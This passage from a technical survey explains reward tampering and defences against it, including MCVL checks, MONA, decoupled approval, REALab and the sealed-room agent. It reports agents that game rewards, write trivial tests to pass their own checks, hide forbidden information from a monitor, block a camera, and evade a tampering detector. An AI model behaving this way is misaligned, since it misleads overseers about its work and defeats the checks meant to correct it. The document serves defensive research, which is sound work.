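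The last column weakens the case for screening, because freezing the reward model was enough in five of the seven tasks, without any forecasts. The clearest evidence that screening helps comes from Absent Supervisor, where nine of the ten runs with a frozen reward model did worse than the worst Oracle run. The observed return was also low, which suggests that the frozen model was simply inaccurate once the supervisor was sometimes missing. In one Ant run, the agent found and exploited errors in the frozen model, and its true performance collapsed.

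Another common safeguard penalises the agent by λ times its distance from a known safe policy. For each gridworld run, Opryshko and colleagues calculated whether any λ would rank the Oracle's policy above both the frozen policy and the exploiting one. For Rocks and Diamonds, no λ worked in any of the ten runs. The Oracle's policy was far from the safe one, so a penalty strong enough to rule out exploitation also ruled out improvement. For Absent Supervisor, a suitable λ existed in 40–100% of runs, depending on how they measured distance and added randomness to the policies.

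### Which parts of the check matter

Several variants tested in Box Moving show why the algorithm forecasts so far ahead. When the agent compared its policy before and after a single training update, it didn't reliably avoid the spurious reward, because one update hardly changes behaviour. By the time many updates have changed it, the reward model and value estimates have learned from the same experiences and already favour the exploit. A forecast lets the agent judge the changed behaviour using the reward model and value estimates from before those updates. When forecasts were too short, the agent still learned the exploit, but more slowly.

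Discarding every experience with a surprising reward also worked less well, because some surprises are useful. Keeping suspicious experiences but replacing their rewards with a large penalty was less effective too. The forecast policies also learned from the penalties to avoid the exploit, so the check had less to detect.

Without practice, MCVL did no better than the base learner. Some runs avoided the exploit after only 100 steps of practice, and all ten did after 300, although most hadn't learned the best policy by then.

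The check was less reliable when the full game looked different from the practice version. In Absent Supervisor, drawing ten supervisors instead of one changed only the game's appearance, but the networks' reward predictions became inaccurate and the agent detected harmful experiences less consistently. Removing two walls had a similar effect.

### What the designer has to provide

To get clean starting data for the gridworlds, the researchers removed the exploit from the practice version, which a designer can do only after finding it. For the robots, random movements produced clean enough data because they rarely trigger the undeserved reward. Neither method works if the exploit is easy to find by chance and the designer doesn't know about it.

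Selecting data by observed reward doesn't help, because successful tampering scores well. Khalifa and colleagues kept only example solutions that passed the tests, but some of these passed by cheating. They ended up in Qwen2.5-7B's training data, and the cheating later spread through the model. The researchers also trained three smaller models on sets of 2,000 examples, of which 5%, 10% or 20% contained cheating. Cheating emerged sooner at the two higher percentages, but Llama-3.2-3B eventually cheated about 80% of the time at all three.

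Training on data that contains no cheating may still make a model cheat more. *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* describes an experiment in which a language model answered programming problems under a prompt that encouraged cheating. The researchers kept 146 honest answers and trained models on them without the prompt. GPT-4o then cheated more often than before, apparently because the answers still contained a lot of reasoning about passing the tests. GPT-4.1, which had cheated often to begin with, cheated less after the training. MCVL suits this problem in principle, since it evaluates an experience by what the agent would learn from it, but it works only with value-based learners that can reuse old experience.

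The practice data also sets the standard by which the agent judges later experiences. If the designer corrects an initial reward function that wrongly favoured rocks, the new rewards will teach the agent to gather diamonds. But the old reward model scores that policy lower, so the agent may reject the experiences that would correct its behaviour. Opryshko and colleagues warn that a poor initial evaluator can entrench bad preferences. To change the task, a designer would probably have to switch off the check and repeat the practice stage.

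The check needs a way to simulate the forecast policies, and nearly all the tests used the environment itself. In one version of Box Moving, the agent instead used a model learned from 50 episodes of random movement, which worked equally well. In Tomato Watering, the check worked only with a model that tracked which tomatoes were really watered; accurately predicting what the agent sees was not enough. Belief-based rewards have the same requirement. The researchers supplied the Tomato Watering model, so the experiment doesn't show that an agent could learn one.

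The environment must also allow a fair comparison. In Rocks and Diamonds, the agent can't move a rock out of the goal area. When both simulations started after the agent had pushed a rock in, they gave the same result, so the researchers started them from the beginning of the game instead. An agent in the real world can't always go back to the beginning, even in simulation.

Each check on Ant or HalfCheetah takes 20,000 training updates and 200,000 simulated steps. Most rewards match their predictions and need no check, so total training time was only 1.8 times as long on Reacher, 3.0 times on Ant and 4.2 times on HalfCheetah.

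However, skipping those checks can let small amounts of tampering through. In the gridworlds, rewards ranged from −1 to 1 and the agent checked only differences of at least 0.05, so tampering that added 0.04 would go unchecked. The reward model would then learn the new level, and a further 0.04 could get through in the same way. The designer can prevent this by checking every experience, but that takes much more computation.

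### An agent that plans to tamper

MCVL controls what the agent learns from, but the base learner still chooses the agent's actions. The check comes after the reward has arrived, so the agent must tamper at least once before the algorithm can reject that experience. In the experiments, resetting the game undid the damage. But if an agent's first act of tampering shut its operators out, discarding the experience afterwards would not restore their access.

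The agents in these tests also had no way to foresee the undeserved reward. A planner might foresee it, for example if it had read a description of its own reward system. The earlier robot can install a reward function that always gives 1. If its reward model correctly predicts the altered reward, the robot values tampering at 99 and cleaning at 80, as a standard agent does, so it tampers. The reward of 1 then matches the prediction, so the experience enters the buffer without a check.

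Checking every experience wouldn't help, because the same reward model would also score the tampering policy at about 99. MCVL detects tampering only until the reward model predicts high reward for it. To stop this planner, the designer would have to score its plans before it acts, using a reward model that rates the cleaning itself instead of predicting the reward the agent will receive.

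## Shortening the horizon and separating feedback from the action it rates

With a discount factor γ of 0.99, the planner that can install a new reward function values tampering at 99 and cleaning at 80. At γ = 0.5, the same tampering is worth 0.5 × 2 = 1 and cleaning is worth 1.6, so the robot cleans. It still maximises observed reward, but over a shorter horizon. A designer can also keep the agent as a reward maximiser and make sure that an action can't corrupt the feedback that rates it.

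### What a short horizon removes

The table uses the earlier task reward of 0.8 per step. It compares a tampering reward of 1 per step with one of 800. The last column shows the present value of an honest job that gives a reward of 100 after 20 steps.

| γ | Longest worthwhile preparation, tampering pays 1 | Same, tampering pays 800 | Present value of the honest job |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 22 steps | 687 steps | 81.8 |
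| 0.9 | 2 steps | 65 steps | 12.2 |
| 0.5 | 0 steps | 9 steps | 0.0001 |
| 0 | 0 steps | 0 steps | 0 |

A low γ prevents most slow tampering, but the agent will still tamper if the reward is large enough. A fixed cut-off is stricter because a return that stops after five steps excludes any reward on the sixth, however large. The designer also has to reset the environment between episodes, because a sensor cover left on from one episode would let the agent tamper in the next without any preparation.

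Neither method stops tampering that increases reward immediately, such as a false grade in the self-grading experiment. Raising the current step's reward from 0.8 to 1 gains the agent 0.2 even at γ = 0.

Shortening the horizon can severely reduce performance on long tasks. In the hallway example at the start, the robot chooses the more valuable garage over the kitchen only if γ is above 0.8. Taking one unrewarded step to prepare for tampering also becomes worthwhile at exactly 0.8, so any γ low enough to rule out that step also sends the robot to the kitchen.

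### Foresight from an overseer

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, try to keep the short horizon without giving up long tasks. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Training optimises each step alone, but an overseer adds a reward for how useful the action seems for the future:

$$\pi(s_t) = \arg\max_a \left[\, r^I(s_t,a) + r^A(s_t,a) \,\right]$$

Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the overseer's approval. In the hallway, the immediate rewards are 4 for the kitchen and 0 for the garage. If the overseer predicts the later rewards correctly and discounts them at 0.9, the approvals are 1.71 and 6.66. The totals are 5.71 and 6.66, so the robot goes to the garage even though it doesn't look ahead itself.

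A plan to tamper gets this help only if the overseer thinks its first step is useful. In the causal influence diagram, the action still leads to the present reward and approval, but the agent no longer chooses it to maximise later rewards. The agent therefore still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about the present action.

Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval equals the best achievable future reward, a MONA agent does as well as an ordinary optimal one, and they offer this as evidence that the method need not reduce performance. But if "reward" here means observed reward and tampering increases it, the same approval would lead the agent to tamper, so the protection depends on the overseer not valuing the tampering plan.

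### Two experiments with language models

Farquhar and colleagues trained Gemini 1.5 Flash on two tasks of two steps each. Ordinary reinforcement learning and MONA used the same rewards at each step and differed only in whether the second step's reward also reinforced the first step.

In the programming task, the model writes ten tests and then code, and it earns reward when the code passes the tests. Another model rates the tests for correctness but not for how much of the problem they cover. The trained model thus writes part of its own reward function, and deliberately choosing trivial tests is a mild form of reward-function tampering.

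After about 500 training steps, the ordinary model typically wrote one trivial test ten times. For a sorting problem, it tested only the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, and its code returned the input unchanged. A penalty of 0.002 per character probably encouraged such short answers. The MONA model's code sorted the list. Over ten runs of each method, MONA earned less observed reward but did better on separate, high-quality tests.

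In the loan task, the model can evade a monitor, which is closer to exploiting a reward function than to tampering. The model summarises a loan application, then accepts or rejects it based on the summary alone. It gets a reward of 1 if its decision matches the label and −1 otherwise. In the artificial data, the applicant's cash flow matches the label 70% of the time and nationality matches it every time. A model that doesn't use nationality can therefore average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. A monitor penalises summaries that mention nationality.

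The ordinary model scored above 0.4 while its monitor penalty stayed below 0.002, and MONA scored about 0.4. The ordinary model had learned to describe the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. When the researchers changed only the nationality on each application, its reward fell sharply, while MONA's hardly changed.

A designer can treat a score above the maximum that permitted methods can earn as a warning, and can change the forbidden information to see whether the model relies on it. Using the monitor alone would have given false reassurance. The monitor may also have had little to do with the hiding, because the ordinary model behaved in much the same way when the researchers accidentally rewarded it for mentioning nationality.

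### Blocking the camera

The third experiment, Camera Dropbox, tests tampering that takes many steps. On a 4 × 4 board, an agent has to push one of two boxes into a hole. A camera monitors the bottom row and ends the episode when it detects a box going in. If the agent first blocks the camera's view with one box, it can get both boxes into the hole.

Each box earns an observed reward of 1, and each step subtracts 0.01. The intended reward is 1 for the first box and −1 for the second. Suppose the honest route takes 6 steps and the route that blocks the camera takes 16. The observed returns are 0.94 and 1.84, but the intended rewards, leaving out the step penalties, are 1 and 0. An extra box offsets the penalty for 100 extra steps, and an episode lasts at most 50, so blocking the camera always increases the observed return if there is time for it.

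The agent's policy was calculated for different horizons. Approval came from the values of an agent that pushes in only one box, with random noise added to imitate a fallible overseer.

| Setting | Result |
|---|---|
| One-step horizon, accurate approval | Pushes in one box and doesn't learn to block the camera |
| Long horizon, accurate approval | Learns to block the camera |
| Noisy approval | Needs a longer horizon to do the task reliably, but some horizons still give good work without blocking |
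| No approval | Needs a longer horizon to do the task at all |
| More boxes needed to block the camera | Longer horizons remain safe |

The last row matches the delay calculation. PPO showed the same contrast over ten runs: ordinary training led to a blocked camera, and MONA led to a single box. MONA also removed the trick when training started from a policy that always blocked the camera, so its success doesn't depend on the agent failing to discover the trick.

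No box starts at the edge of the board, so the camera's view is always clear at first. If somebody else had left a box blocking the view, a one-step agent in position to push in the second box would probably do so, because it would earn 1 immediately.

The overseer was also unusually well informed, since its approval came from a policy that already did the task as intended. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) reproduced the public code, confirmed the contrast between ordinary PPO and MONA, and added several ways to learn the overseer's approval instead.

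### Approval that depends on results

Approval can bring back the unwanted behaviour if the designer computes it by carrying out the rest of the task and measuring the result. In a loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues gave each summary to a frozen model, let it make the loan decision, and used the resulting reward as approval. The trained model again learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summaries, although training still optimised only one step. The frozen model responded to the tone, so summaries that used it received higher approval.

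The safest approval they describe comes from an overseer who asks whether the action would help the overseer finish the task personally. This is restrictive, because the agent gains nothing from a good plan that the overseer can't complete. An overseer who instead judges how useful the action would be to the agent can approve more plans. A prediction market could judge still more plans, but traders might foresee that a hidden code will earn a high reward and approve it without telling anyone why. At the other extreme, an overseer who observes the actual outcome and works backwards from it to rate the action has recreated ordinary reinforcement learning.

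MONA also can't prevent hacking within one step. In the programming task, the model could still write code that recognises each test and returns the expected answer. A designer therefore has to make steps small enough to judge, and inspect single steps as well as final results. Lower observed reward than in ordinary training is normal and doesn't show that MONA has failed. In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues didn't recommend MONA for the systems of the time because they thought developers could still detect and repair most reward hacking.

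### An agent in a sealed room

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) relies on the end of an episode to restrain a highly capable agent. The agent runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. The agent prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and rewards between 0 and 1. The agent maximises only the total reward of the current episode.

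Opening the door ends the episode, and any remaining steps give a reward of 0. If 60 steps remain and each would give 0.8, persuading the operator to leave would lose the agent 48 in reward. Anything the operator then did outside would come too late to raise that episode's reward. The agent can still gain reward by deceiving or pressuring the operator inside the room, and a convincing wrong answer gets the same reward as a correct one.

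The agent also has to believe that outside events can't affect its reward. But as with the box and the camera, its past rewards are also consistent with the wrong theory that its reward is whatever the computer's memory ends up containing. An agent that believed this might trick the operator into starting a process that later changes the memory.

Cohen and colleagues discourage the wrong theory by penalising models that need more memory to predict what happens during an episode. A model that uses ℓ memory cells gets a starting weight proportional to $\beta^\ell$, where β is between 0 and 1. At β = 0.1, ten extra cells divide the weight by ten billion. They assume that any sufficiently accurate model in which outside events affect the episode's reward needs more memory than the true model. Under this assumption, the probability that the agent eventually settles permanently on harmless models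 approaches 1 as β approaches 0.

They also prove that the agent eventually earns at least as much reward as a human mentor who sometimes chooses its actions. Neither result covers the early period, when the agent is still learning. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021) offers only informal arguments about that period and acknowledges that the design is not practical. The evidence for the memory assumption is also weak. Among the better agents on a public leaderboard, those for larger environments used more memory, but this does not directly compare theories of reward.

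An operator could watch for attempts by the agent to influence events after the door opens, such as instructions unrelated to the task. These would suggest that the agent holds the wrong theory. Their absence would be weaker evidence against this, since a capable agent could disguise them.

### Whether short-horizon training gives short-horizon thinking

A horizon in the training rule limits which rewards strengthen an action, but not directly what the trained network computes. Language models trained to predict only the next token still write coherent paragraphs, and Farquhar and colleagues accept that a myopically trained agent can follow plans that last many steps.

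The researcher Richard Ngo argues that an agent trained with a short horizon may learn to optimise for something internal. For example, if the network learns a general habit of seeking reward, it might apply that habit to rewards beyond its training horizon. A model could also bring long-term aims from earlier training. MONA would remove a reason to learn multi-step hacking, but it would not remove those aims.

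The evidence so far is limited. Anthropic's deliberately trained reward seeker showed no sign of pursuing reward beyond its current episode, which suggests that a training horizon can carry over to behaviour. But that horizon was a whole episode, far longer than one step. A designer can test whether an agent keeps to its training horizon by offering it an action that loses a little approval now but makes tampering possible later. If the agent repeatedly takes that action, it is either planning past its training horizon or has some other reason to prefer the action.

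### Corrupt rewards and other sources of information

Even a one-step agent needs feedback it can trust. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt and colleagues add a corruption function C to an ordinary MDP. It turns the true reward $\dot r$ in each state into the observed reward $\hat r$:

$$\hat r(s) = C_s(\dot r(s))$$

In the shower that short-circuits the robot's sensor, C gives 1 whatever the true reward is.

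The impossibility result compares a world with its mirror image, in which every true reward r becomes 1 − r and the corruption changes so that the observed rewards stay the same. The agent can't distinguish the two worlds, however much experience it gathers, so it behaves identically in both. If it earns 70 in true reward over 100 steps in one world, it earns 30 in the other. It follows that, if no form of corruption is ruled out, every policy's worst-case loss is at least half that of the worst policy.

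As with the shower, information from elsewhere can settle which rewards are true. Suppose there are two states, each with a true reward of 0 or 1, and at most one state gives false information. An ordinary agent sees 0 in the first state and 1 in the second. The true rewards could be 0 and 1, 0 and 0, or 1 and 1. If the agent can ask about both states from either one, and gets the answer "0 and 1" in each, those must be the true rewards, because any other pair would require both states to be giving false information.

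Everitt and colleagues compare several sources of such information. An agent that watches a person act learns mainly about states within easy reach, and the researchers construct a case where an agent misreads an action and ends up permanently in the wrong state. Stories can describe almost any state, and a supervisor can evaluate distant states while the agent is in a safe laboratory. The researchers expect an agent that combines sources to be safest. A designer would look for disagreement between the sources, but agreement is reassuring only if the sources don't share the same error.

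An agent with no other source of information about reward can reduce its risk by choosing at random among states with high observed reward. If at most 0.1% of states are corrupt, this loses at most about 0.06 in true reward per step on average. This bound holds only if the agent can stay in the state it picks and many states have high true reward. Choosing at random gives no protection if nearly all the high scores come from tampering.

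### Rating an action the agent did not take

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) separates feedback from the executed action at each step. The agent draws two actions independently from the same policy, carries out one and asks the supervisor to rate the other. Training then makes the rated action more or less likely. The rating covers an action's long-term usefulness, so the agent optimises it with γ = 0.

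In their two-action example, the supervisor rates the task 1 and tampering 0. Taking the tampering action adds 10 to whatever rating arrives on that step. If the agent currently picks each action half the time, a policy-gradient update changes the log-odds of tampering by half the observed rating, upwards if the rated action is tampering and downwards if it is the task. The table leaves out the learning rate.

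| Action taken | Action rated | Observed rating | Change in log-odds of tampering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Task | 1 | −0.5 |
| Task | Tampering | 0 | 0 |
| Tampering | Task | 11 | −5.5 |
| Tampering | Tampering | 10 | +5.0 |

Ordinary training rates the action taken, so only the top and bottom rows occur. Their average is +2.25, so the agent learns to tamper. With decoupling, all four rows are equally likely and the average is −0.25, the same as without corruption. The extra 10 raises the rating of both actions equally, so its effects cancel.

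They cancel only on average. The standard deviation of a single update is about 3.7, so the agent needs roughly 220 updates before the typical error in the average is as small as the useful signal. Larger corruption would require more updates.

The result also assumes that tampering adds the same amount to every rating. Suppose instead that it adds 10 only to ratings of tampering. The third row's rating becomes 1 and its change becomes −0.5, so the average becomes +1 and the agent learns to tamper. If the agent currently tampers with probability p, the average is p(1 − p)(10p − 1), which is positive only when p is above 10%. This supports Uesato and colleagues' suggestion that decoupling may still work under weaker assumptions if tampering is rare at the start.

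Q-learning needs a further correction. As its policy changes during training, the agent asks about tampering more in the periods when it tampers more, so ratings of tampering are inflated more often. Making each update larger when the agent rarely asks about the action being rated removes this bias. In the two-action example, Q-learning favoured the task more than 80% of the time in 98 of 100 runs with the correction, 15 without it, and none without decoupling.

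### Results in REALab

Uesato and colleagues then tested the method in REALab, Kumar and colleagues' simulator, which stores feedback as the distance between two movable blocks. In the main task, the agent collects small apples worth 1, then opens a door to reach a large apple worth 10. An episode counts as tampering if the stored feedback ever differs from the true feedback by more than 10.

| Training | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
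|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Same, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning with protected rewards | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent in the last row had no reason to touch the blocks, so its 6% is probably accidental. One-step approval produced most of the improvement, even without decoupling. Agents trained that way mostly collected apples, but threw a block when they came across one on their route. Decoupling reduced this remaining, immediate tampering. In a second task, agents trained with each approval method tampered in only 1–3% of episodes, with or without decoupling, but the approval signal in that task itself discouraged tampering.

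These results come from two runs per method. The approval came from a network already trained on the true rewards, so the experiment doesn't show that people could give equally good ratings. Rating an action that never happens may be harder than rating one that does, since the supervisor has to imagine its results. Kumar and colleagues also note that the blocks are less closely connected to the task than human feedback is in real life, which makes tampering less likely in REALab.

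Farquhar and colleagues later described their frozen-model test as conceptually related to decoupled approval. The test's failure shows that separating the agent from the process that completes the task isn't enough if the rating still depends on an outcome the agent can influence. The test didn't include independent sampling of the rated action, so its failure doesn't contradict the REALab result.

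A designer shouldn't train an agent against the only tampering detector, as the penalty in the table shows. The detector caught every tampering episode by an ordinary agent that wasn't in its training data. But an agent trained against the detector learned to move the two blocks a little at a time, and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes. Uesato and colleagues suggest using a detector to decide whether to deploy a system, though an agent may still learn to evade it.

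A designer can check decoupled approval directly by keeping a copy of each rating where the agent can't reach it and comparing that copy with the rating the agent receives. The designer can also compare how different actions' ratings change after suspected tampering. In the two-action example, the task should stay 1 point ahead of tampering even when both ratings rise by 10. If tampering moves ahead, the corruption no longer cancels, and further training may reinforce tampering.
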